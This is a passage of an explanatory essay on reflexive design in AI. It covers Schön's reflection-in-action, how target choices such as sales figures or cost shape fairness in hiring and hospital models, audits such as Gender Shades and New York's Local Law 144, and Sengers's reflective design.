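# Reflexive design: examining values and impacts while an AI system is being built

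## Where values enter an AI system, and what it means to reflect in action

In reflexive design, the people building a technology examine, as they work, which values their choices carry and whom those choices will affect. A value here is something people consider important, such as fairness, privacy or autonomy, that a technical choice can serve or damage. These practitioners include engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers and the workers who label data. The idea goes back to Donald Schön (1930–1997), an American philosopher by training who studied how professionals think on the job. Phoebe Sengers and colleagues brought it into computing in 2005 as "reflective design", and Benjamin Fish and Luke Stark later developed it into a method for formal models, which are mathematical representations that people use to describe, predict or decide.

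Writers on AI usually contrast reflexive design with the fairness audit, which measures whether a system's errors or decisions differ between groups of people. Audits usually happen after a system is finished, and often when it is already in use. Advocates of reflexive design argue that by then the developers have settled many of the important questions, sometimes without noticing that they involved values. Whether this is true depends on when in the process developers make those choices.

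### One model, from problem to use

Suppose a company needs sales staff, receives more applications than its recruiters can read, and asks its data scientists for a model that ranks the applicants from best to worst. The work will pass through a development lifecycle, the stages from choosing a problem through data, modelling and testing to deployment and maintenance. The company has already made a value choice, before any work on data, by deciding that it has a ranking problem. It could have hired another recruiter, or drawn lots among everyone who met the stated requirements. Ranking saves time, but it means that many applicants will never have a person read what they wrote.

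Next the team must choose what the model will predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) uses hiring to show how much is decided at this step. Someone has to define a "good" employee in measurable terms. An employer may want personable sales staff, find that hard to measure, and settle on sales figures because the company already records them. Sales figures are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The model will identify people with high predicted sales, which is narrower than identifying good employees.

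Drawing on earlier legal work by Barocas and Andrew Selbst, they give three reasons why the choice of target can make a model unfair. The chosen quality may be more common in one group than another, when a different target would have served the business just as well with less disparity. The company may measure the quality less accurately for some groups. Or the available data may predict it better for some groups than for others. Mismeasurement is the worst of these. If managers have always given the best sales territories to men, the sales records understate what women can do, and so will a model trained on them. Testing won't reveal the problem because the test data come from the same records, so the model will score well just by predicting the recorded figures.

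*FairTargetSim* (2024) is an interactive simulator that shows how the choice of target affects a model. The user writes two definitions of the target, and the program builds a model from each using the same real psychometric test data, then shows how the two models differ in fairness and overall performance. Its developers complained that engineers often take the target as given, while hiring managers either don't understand that the choice has consequences or don't know there is a choice. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a review of fairness choices across the whole machine-learning process, describes a simpler check, which is to test whether the proposed target predicts other outcomes that should accompany it. For example, if the employees with the highest sales also draw the most customer complaints, the company may want to define a "good" employee differently.

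The later stages take less explaining, but each has a choice in it.

- **Data.** The company has performance records only for people it once hired, so past recruiters' preferences decide whom the model can learn from. The team also chooses which facts about an applicant it may use. Gaps in employment may predict sales, and they also tend to mark people who have cared for children or been ill.
- **Labels.** A label is the recorded answer for each past case, here "good" or "not good". Somebody must decide whether a year of low sales during parental leave counts.
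- **Error costs.** The model can pass over someone who would have done well, or put forward someone who would not. The applicant bears most of the cost of the one mistake and the company most of the cost of the other, so weighting them means deciding whose loss counts for more.
- **Threshold.** The team turns a score into a decision by drawing a line, perhaps at the top tenth. Moving the line trades one kind of error against the other.
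- **Use.** Recruiters may read the whole list in ranked order or only the part above the line. The company decides whether a rejected applicant can ask for a human reader, and whether anyone will revisit the model when the job changes.

### Two ways of measuring a difference between groups

Auditors and developers have many measures of group fairness, and two of them do much of the work in practice. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects:

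$$\text{selection rate}_g=\frac{\text{people in group } g \text{ whom the system selects}}{\text{all people in group } g}$$

The false positive rate looks only at the people whom the system ought not to select, and gives the share of them that it selects anyway:

$$\text{false positive rate}_g=\frac{\text{people in } g \text{ whom the system wrongly selects}}{\text{all people in } g \text{ whom it ought not to select}}$$

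Take 100 applicants from each of two groups, and suppose for the moment that someone knows who would do well in the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 60 | 40 |
| Would not do well | 40 | 60 |
| Selected, and would do well | 36 | 28 |
| Selected, and would not | 4 | 12 |
| **Selection rate** | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| **False positive rate** | 4/40 = 10% | 12/60 = 20% |

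The model selects both groups at the same rate, but its false positive rate is twice as high for one group as for the other. Which group this hurts depends on the use. In hiring, a false positive is an applicant who gets a chance that a perfect model would have refused, so the group with the higher rate is in one sense luckier. In the example, the model also turns away a larger share of the capable people in group A (24 of 60, or 40%) than in group B (12 of 40, or 30%). In a system that flags people for fraud, a false positive is an innocent person under investigation.

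The two measures also need different evidence. Anyone who can see the decisions and the group membership can compute a selection rate. A false positive rate requires knowing how people would have performed, which the company never learns for the applicants it rejected. In practice the team will compute the rate on past employees, using the same labels it trained on, including any errors in them. Neither rate measures whether sales figures were a sensible target.

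### How a real team arrived at its target

The process Passi and Barocas saw was messier than the hiring example, which makes it sound as if a team sits down and chooses. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017, and they describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep paying.

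People in the company disagreed about what quality meant, but after some discussion they agreed that a good lead for a dealer is a person whom that dealer would finance. The task was therefore to match each person with a likely dealer. However, few dealers shared their approval decisions, and the data scientists judged that they had too little data for matching. The business side then turned to credit scores, which the firm had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as overlapping ranges from different affiliates. According to market analysis and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the team reduced the problem to two classes, above 500 and below. People in the 476–525 range could belong to either class, and the models did slightly better than a coin flip on them. The team tried free tax data without success and decided against buying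 commercial data that it could not try out first. The project stopped two months later.

The target had changed from what a particular dealer would do to whether a person's credit score was above or below 500. With matching, nearly every lead has some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cut-off, people below 500 might never reach one, including people whom dealers had financed in the past. Matching isn't clearly fairer, though, because it would also have reproduced any prejudices in dealers' earlier decisions. Passi and Barocas decline to rank the two, which seems right. They object that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either. It changed the target because of the data it had, what more data would cost, and what kind of task it thought a model could manage. The case is good evidence of how a value choice can be made without debate. It is only one project in one company,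 so it gives little indication of how often this happens, although they report similar dynamics in other projects there.

### Schön's account of professional work

Schön's theory helps describe the kind of thinking the CarCorp team often did during its work. His book *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) opens by attacking what he called "technical rationality", the belief that professional work consists of applying scientific theory and technique to problems. *What is Reflection-In-Action?* (Yanow and Tsoukas, 2009) says this belief treats the practitioner as someone who picks the best model or tool for a problem that is already defined. Schön objected that problems are seldom defined in advance. Somebody first has to decide what to pay attention to and what would count as an improvement, and no technique settles that. Technical rationality covers the choice of the best algorithm for predicting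 sales figures, but not the decision to predict them.

In Schön's alternative, most skilled work relies on knowing-in-action, the competence that people show in what they do but often cannot put into words. An experienced analyst, for example, may glance at a column of numbers and sense that something is wrong. People work this way until something surprises them. They may then reflect on the spot on how they have understood the problem, and try something new. This small experiment tests the new understanding and also changes the situation.

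His best-known illustration comes from an architecture studio, in the chapter *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*. A student, Petra, is designing an elementary school for a sloping site, and she is stuck because she can't fit the shape of the building to the contours of the land. So far she has succeeded only with the classrooms. Six small units were too slight to do much with, so she grouped them into three L-shapes, which also put neighbouring grades next to each other. Her teacher, Quist, looks at the drawings, lays tracing paper over them and begins to draw and talk.

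Quist thinks Petra has set herself the wrong problem. He says the site is too "screwy" to give the building its order, so she should impose a geometry of her own, even an arbitrary one, and break it open later if it doesn't work. Schön calls this reframing. Quist takes the parallel lines that the L-shapes suggest and carves them into the hill. The ground drops about fifteen feet over the length of the three classrooms, which allows steps of up to five feet between them. That is roughly the height of the tallest child, so the steps can make nooks for children, which nobody had set out to design. A gallery that Petra had thought of as a passage becomes a soft area behind the classrooms, "a kind of garden", and by the end of the twenty-minute review Quist is calling it, in a minor way, the major thing. This gives him a reason to object to the position of the administration block, which would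 spoil the idea. The new layout "works slightly" with the contours that Petra had been unable to work with.

Quist attends to what Schön metaphorically calls the situation's "back-talk". A designer's moves always have effects beyond the ones intended, and a good designer treats those effects as information. Quist judges each move by whether he likes its results, whether it respects what earlier moves committed him to, and what new problems and possibilities it opens up.

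Schön concedes one limit of the example: Quist is so fluent that he never visibly makes a mistake, and he hardly reflects on his own way of working. Another limit matters more for AI. Schön lists twelve "design domains", such as siting, scale, form and use, from which designers draw the standards they judge by. Some come up constantly in Quist's review, but cost never does. Designers can only be surprised in a domain they are already watching. The CarCorp team fits this well. It met one surprise after another in its data and reframed its problem each time, much as Schön describes. Its domains included accuracy, price and the dealers' wishes, but it considered the position of a person with a score of 490 only as a difficulty for the classifier.

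### Reflection during the work, after it, and on oneself

Schön separated reflection-in-action, which happens while the work is going on and can still alter it, from reflection-on-action, which looks back afterwards. A team that notices odd rankings during testing and rethinks its labels is reflecting in action, while a team that meets a month after launch to ask what went wrong is reflecting on action. The distinction is not always clear. Yanow and Tsoukas treat the two as ends of a continuum, and point out that one of Schön's examples of reflection-in-action, in which he runs into a problem while building a gate, seems closer to stopping work to think. *Bringing Design to Software*, which applies his ideas to programs, classifies even a designer's pause to "stop and think" in the middle of a project as reflection-on-action.

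Michael Eraut, who studied how professionals learn, raised a more basic objection in a 1994 book and again in a 1995 article. He wrote that when time is very short and people must decide fast, "the scope for reflection is extremely limited" (quoted in Mark K. Smith's *Donald Schon (Schön)*, an encyclopedia entry first published in 2001). A teacher facing a restless class, for example, acts first and thinks later. If Eraut is right, either reflection-in-action is rare or the term describes something other than reflection.

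Yanow and Tsoukas partly agree, finding Schön's use of the term equivocal, but they argue that people respond to surprise in more than one way. People adjust to a small malfunction spontaneously, with hardly any conscious thought, while a complete breakdown makes them stop and examine what they are doing. Fast responses also depend on preparation, as a jazz player's improvising depends on patterns practised for years. Smith adds that when people look back on one case, they form ideas that they use in the next. Schön himself counted reflection as "in action" for as long as action could still affect the outcome, which might be minutes or months.

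By that measure, Eraut's objection applies much less to AI development than to teaching or firefighting. The CarCorp project ran for months, so its members had time to ask who would lose out from a cut-off at 500. Deadlines can take that time away, but companies can change how they run their projects.

A more serious concern for developers is that reflection, in Schön's theory, starts with surprise, and some of the worst faults in a model cause none. If the labels and the test data share the same bias, the accuracy figures look fine and nobody has a reason to stop. Practitioners who want to catch such faults have to look for surprises, for instance by computing error rates for each group or by asking a saleswoman how the company assigns territories.

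Developers may also have to examine themselves, moving from reflection to reflexivity. Reflection can be limited to the system, such as asking why the model ranks people with career breaks so low. Reflexivity also examines the people asking, including their assumptions, position and power. They might ask why a career break seemed a natural thing to include, who on the team has ever had one, and who was able to insist on sales figures. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that private self-questioning is not enough and that reflexivity should be a public practice, a capability spread across many people and institutions. This matters in practice because a team of similar people can question itself sincerely and still miss what an outsider would quickly see.

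### Which values, and when to look

Schön's theory describes how good practitioners think but leaves open what they should care about. One critic, quoted by Smith, found the concept "quite empty of content". Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed at the University of Washington, supplies some of that content. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, presents it as a way to account for human values throughout the design process, using three kinds of investigation that designers repeat and combine. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask whom a system affects, including people who never use it, which values are at stake and how those values conflict. For the hiring model, the people affected would include rejected applicants. In the empirical investigation, designers study the people concerned. Northeastern University's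 teaching guide *Three Modes of Investigation* explains that designers cannot build values into a technology without first knowing who will use it, how those people live and what they hold dear. In the technical investigation, designers examine how particular features of a system help or hinder a value, as Friedman and colleagues did with web browser cookies and informed consent. A team building an applicant-ranking model might check whether it can provide a reason to a rejected applicant.

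All of this assumes developers can foresee enough to make early thinking worthwhile. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, change has become expensive and slow. He gave the example of the motor car, whose makers could easily have altered the design in 1908, when nobody could have predicted how cars would pollute the air. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because early technologies are still changing and their effects appear only as people deploy them, scale them up and build social and economic life around them.

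Both audits and early reflection face this dilemma. An auditor who examines the hiring model after a year of use can count real decisions, but by then the company has signed contracts and reorganised its recruiting around the rankings. A team that reflects before writing any code can change the target in an afternoon, but is partly guessing at the harm. CarCorp's cut-off would have followed the same pattern. Moving it took almost no effort in June 2017. Had the product shipped, dealers would have received only people scoring above 500, and Passi and Barocas expect that this would have shaped whom the dealers financed later.

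As Genus and Stirling recount, Collingridge advised keeping several options open and favouring technologies that people can correct when problems emerge. For a hiring model, this could mean having people still read some applications for comparison, or signing a contract that lets the company drop the system. He also thought that people could learn from similar decisions before they had experience with the technology itself. Audits therefore have a second use, because a fault measured in one finished system shows the builders of the next where to look.

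## Audits of finished systems: face analysis and a hospital risk score

Two audits, published in 2018 and 2019, show how much outsiders can learn by measuring a finished product. The first tested software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The second examined a score that an American hospital used to choose patients for extra care. Both audits describe systems as they were years ago, and the companies in the first audit replaced their products within months.

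### Gender Shades

Developers usually judge face software on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled photographs. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked who appeared in two benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. In the first, which a US government agency had released as geographically diverse, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a product could get all of them wrong and still score above 95%.

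Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The portraits were public and free to use, and these parliaments had unusually high shares of women. Three annotators labelled each face for gender and for skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and a surgical dermatologist gave the final skin labels. The faces were then split into two groups, the three lighter types and the three darker types. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

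In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers. The table gives the percentage of faces each product misclassified.

| | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
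| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The overall figures show little of this. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces but accounted for roughly 61% of IBM's errors (0.213 × 34.7, or about 7.4 of the 12.1 percentage points). Splitting the results by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would have revealed only part of the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, compared with 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

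To check whether better photographs of the European members explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the 437 members ranged widely in skin type. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They could not explain why, because the companies had not described their training data. Darker skin may have coincided with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that the data lacked.

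The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

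That comparison suggests that publicity worked, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. How far the improvement extended beyond these portraits is less certain. The auditors had kept the test set to themselves, but anyone could have rebuilt it from the published description and tuned a product to it. The results also depend heavily on the scoring. In its own replication, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 17%, because it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

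### The hospital risk score

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing, more appointments and better-coordinated care. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used risk score, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

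The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, and predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a proxy for need, and a plausible one, since sicker people usually receive more care. To look for bias, the researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same outcome on average. Writing *R* for the score and *Y* for the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

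$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The answer depends on which outcome the auditor uses for *Y*. Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs, but Black patients were sicker. In the top 5% of scores, later costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

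The two results are compatible because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same spending, and therefore the same score. Making the cost predictions more accurate would not have removed this bias. The researchers suggest several reasons for the spending gap, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

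They then estimated the effect of a different approach in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures how large the disparity was, but no hospital could select patients this way, because the simulation used health records from the year the score was supposed to predict.

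The more practical estimate came from training new models on the same hospital's data. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. That might be a drawback for a hospital that mainly wants to save money, but not for one that wants to treat the sickest patients.

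Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. The researchers later worked with the algorithm's maker to test a version that predicted a mixture of costs and flare-ups. They did not name the product in the paper. Eight leading insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

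### What the developer could have known

Predicting cost was an ordinary choice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used such algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models. Insurers also record spending completely and in one unit, while health has no single measure. Even a careful developer who compared the accuracy of predictions for Black and White patients could have found almost no difference, because the comparison would have checked the predictions against actual costs.

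Still, the direction of the error was foreseeable. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. The developer could have predicted the number of chronic conditions instead, using diagnosis codes already in the insurance claims. Care programmes of this kind mostly work by preventing sudden deterioration and don't reduce overall costs, which weakens the case for selecting patients by total cost.

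The size of the disparity would have been harder to guess. Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' self-reported race and laboratory results, and a company working from insurance claims may have had neither. But a developer could have seen that cost was a doubtful target without knowing the exact size, by asking whether two equally sick people cost the same to treat and looking up the answer. So Collingridge's worry that knowledge of harm arrives too late applies only weakly here. The scores cannot show whether the developers considered this question and chose cost anyway.

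### What an audit can and cannot establish

Both teams followed much the same procedure. They chose a population, set a correct answer for each person, collected the system's outputs, and compared the errors between groups. When done well, this shows how large a disparity is and whom it affects. Other people can check the figures and repeat the measurement later, which they can't do with the companies' own promises to be fair.

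Auditing a finished system also gives the results some independence from the builder. Buolamwini and Gebru used only the access that any customer could get, so the companies could not choose the test or suppress the results. But because they worked from outside, they could only speculate about causes. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to the choice of target because they had the algorithm's inputs and knew what its maker had trained it to predict. Outside auditors rarely get that information.

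To count a system's errors, auditors first have to decide what the right answer is. The three face products returned either "male" or "female", and the companies did not explain whether they meant sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru had to use the same two labels to count errors, although they called this view of gender reductionist. Their table therefore could not show someone who is neither a man nor a woman. Auditors can dispute the builder's right answer, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in the hospital study by replacing cost with illness, but they need data on the alternative. That study counts against the view that audits only check the surface of a system, because Obermeyer and colleagues questioned how the problem was formulated, which is where Passi and Barocas wanted more debate.

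Other harms do not appear as a difference between groups. After Gender Shades exposed a fault in face analysis software, IBM tried to fix it by assembling a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose owners had not agreed to their use in face recognition. This created a privacy problem that error rates do not measure. Better accuracy can also make some uses more harmful. For example, software that works equally well on everybody makes it easier for police to identify people at a demonstration.

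Deciding whether to sell such software is separate from deciding how accurate it should be. In June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market, even though it had already halved its measured accuracy gap. That same month, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law was in place. Audits had helped draw attention to the issue, since campaigners and legislators cited Gender Shades, but the companies were now responding to concerns about power and policing.

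Audits can also come too late to help the people affected. The hospital data covered 2013 to 2015, but the study did not appear until October 2019, after patients had already missed a place in the care program.

### Moving the audit before release

Companies could avoid some of that delay by auditing their own systems during development. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Before launch, an internal team separate from the product team compares the system with the company's declared principles. The five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates the procedure with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

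In scoping, the auditors read the product request, work out the intended uses and look for similar systems elsewhere. They then write a social impact assessment and an ethical review, which should involve independent experts and people from marginalised groups, since developers often cannot see their own assumptions. Reviewers can also revisit their first assessment and ask whether they might come to regret the decision. This is close to reflexivity as the previous section defined it, and Raji and colleagues also use the word.

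During mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for what and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and what would follow. For the child abuse tool, a false alarm might separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case might end in a child's death. The stakes seem lower for the photo booth, which could still fail to work for autistic people, or for people from cultures where a formal photograph doesn't call for a smile.

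Next the auditors collect the project's documents, or have the team write them if they don't exist. Two important ones are the datasheet, which explains how people gathered a dataset, and the model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The photo booth's datasheet would show that more than three quarters of the faces in the training data belonged to people aged 45 or under.

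In testing, the auditors try to cause the failures they listed earlier. They rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on changes with the engineers. The photo booth might need more varied training data and a trigger that stays off until the customer turns it on. The company might delay or cancel the child abuse tool. The auditors keep a file so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

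Internal audits address weaknesses of outside audits. Internal auditors can see the training data, speak to the people who chose the target, and recommend stopping a project before it affects anyone. They might well have caught the cost proxy, because their interviews are meant to bring out what a metric omits. However, the worked examples are fictional, so they show how the procedure should run but not whether it changes real products. Tests before launch can also miss what happens in use, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a welfare-fraud model.

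Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They also don't say how close the error rates must be for a product to be acceptable. Another weakness is that the process begins with a product request. A review may conclude that the company should abandon the project, but by then someone has promised a client a smile detector, and the auditors have to argue against building it.

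### New York's compulsory audits

New York City went the other way and made outside audits a legal duty. Local Law 144 of 2021 took effect in July 2023. As Vilda Vera Mayuga (2025), who heads the city department that enforces it, told a council hearing, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit. The central figure in it is the impact ratio:

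$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{\text{selection rate}_g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is their rate divided by the men's, 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool. The law covers sex and race or ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy.

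The ratio uses only selection rates, so it cannot show whether a tool rejects a larger share of capable people in one group than in another. For example, the lopsided hiring model in the previous section's table would get a perfect 1.

For tools that give applicants a score, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for this kind of mismatch between the published metric and how employers use the tools.

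The researchers collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can easily change the result. In the example with 50 men and 40 women, suppose that 20 of the rejected applicants who did not state their sex were women. The women's selection rate would fall to 40 in 120, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. When the researchers allowed for such gaps, they found that tools could often breach the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found 13 separate audit reports, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Those ratios offer limited reassurance because they leave out applicants with missing data and employers who published nothing.

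Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although over 98% use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The law doesn't cover all such software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers theirs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one it doesn't cover. Some employers avoided the tools altogether because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That may have protected some applicants, but no audit would show it.

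The city did little to find out which was which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. State auditors found at least 17 problems among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. The city had received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants often don't know that software is screening them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

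DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement and advises employers to prepare for it, though law firms and compliance vendors have an interest in saying so. Stricter enforcement would make more audits public but would not change what they measure. An employer whose tool predicts sales figures would still not have to explain why it chose that target.

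## Reflective design in 2005: a museum guide and a one-bit message

Designers can question their own choices without a law that requires it. *Reflective Design* (2005), by Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, argued that they should do so with everything they build. The four researchers worked at Cornell University in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Their two projects were a museum guide and a coloured dot on a computer screen, and neither made decisions about anyone.

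### What they meant by reflection

They define reflection as "bringing unconscious aspects of experience to conscious awareness", so that people can choose what they had taken for granted. The definition comes from critical theory, a group of traditions that includes Marxism, feminism and psychoanalysis. Enlightenment philosophers had urged people to reason for themselves instead of accepting what the Church taught. Later thinkers added that people reason from assumptions they absorbed without noticing, for instance about race, gender or money. Careful logic won't expose these assumptions because it starts from them.

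Sengers and colleagues thought their own field, human-computer interaction (HCI), had several blind spots. HCI researchers had automated office work without considering workplace politics, and had studied thinking while leaving out emotion. They were also applying methods made for workplaces to the rest of life. In each case, the usual view seemed so natural that people at first found it hard to see that anything was missing. Sengers and colleagues wanted designers to look for such gaps routinely. They also wanted users to reflect, since people pick up habits and values from the devices they live with.

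### What they borrowed

Sengers and colleagues drew on participatory design, in which designers work with the people who will use a system, for the view that design is political and has to answer to several groups. In the Scandinavian UTOPIA project, for example, researchers developed a newspaper layout tool with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, using rough mock-ups to learn how skilled workers might use it. But designers and users who share a value may never discuss it while working together. Designers who practice value sensitive design do raise values nobody has asked about, starting from moral ones such as justice and welfare. Sengers and colleagues wanted to add reflection as a value in its own right.

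Critical design, which Tony Dunne and Fiona Raby developed, uses objects to make people question their values. Bill Gaver and Heather Martin's Dawn Chorus, for example, proposed a bird feeder that trains wild birds to sing the owner's favourite songs. It exaggerates human dominance over animals to make people uneasy about it. But people may dismiss such an object as silly, or miss the irony and think the designers approve.

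Gaver's ludic design is gentler and relies on play and curiosity. For a Dutch housing project with a reputation for crime, designers made benches that displayed slogans written by elderly residents. A more task-focused team might have worked on safety. The residents welcomed the benches, which let them present their lives as richer than the project's reputation suggested.

### Agre and the planning programs

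The most important source was critical technical practice, the method of Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT and later became a social scientist. Sengers and colleagues summarise it in four moves:

1. Identify the core metaphors of a technical field.
2. Notice what people leave at the margins when they work within those metaphors.
3. Invert the metaphors, so that the margin moves to the centre.
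4. Build a technology that embodies the alternative.

Agre's example was AI planning research. In the AI he learned as a student, a program typically worked out a series of steps towards a goal, stored them as a plan and carried them out. Researchers described human behaviour in the same way. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls that they used the word "plan" so loosely that his colleagues could hardly make sense of the idea that people do not live by plans. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads Agre as treating AI as a mathematical kind of philosophy, shaped by metaphors that depend on its history.

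For a couple of years Agre kept detailed notes on episodes from his daily life, including small recurring troubles such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit. The notes convinced him that AI should start from routine dealings with familiar surroundings, not from problem-solving inside the head. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, turned this idea into programs. The better-known one, Chapman's Pengi, played a video game by improvising from moment to moment instead of following a stored plan.

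Their 1987 paper on Pengi became very influential, but AI researchers took up the technique and ignored the criticism behind it, as Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers recount in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (2015). Agre also found fault with the program. Pengi had an overhead view of its world and no body to give it a location, so it retained part of the outlook he wanted to escape. He stopped believing in a clean break with the field's methods. He still thought building things was worthwhile, because some technical difficulties are symptoms of a deeper confusion, and researchers can learn to diagnose them.

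Sengers and colleagues changed when this method is used and who uses it. Agre waited for a technical impasse, but they argue that every design rests on some metaphor and leaves something out, so designers can look for the margins at any time, and so can users. They add that Agre valued criticism mainly as a means to technical progress. This is a little unfair, because in his 1997 chapter he also asks for room to discuss ethics and counts philosophical criticism as a contribution in itself.

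They made a similar change to Schön's theory, in which surprise sets off reflection. They argued that designers should create the trigger themselves, though with something less crude than a pop-up window telling users to reflect. For AI, this is the most useful part of the proposal, because some of a model's worst faults cause no surprise.

### The museum guide

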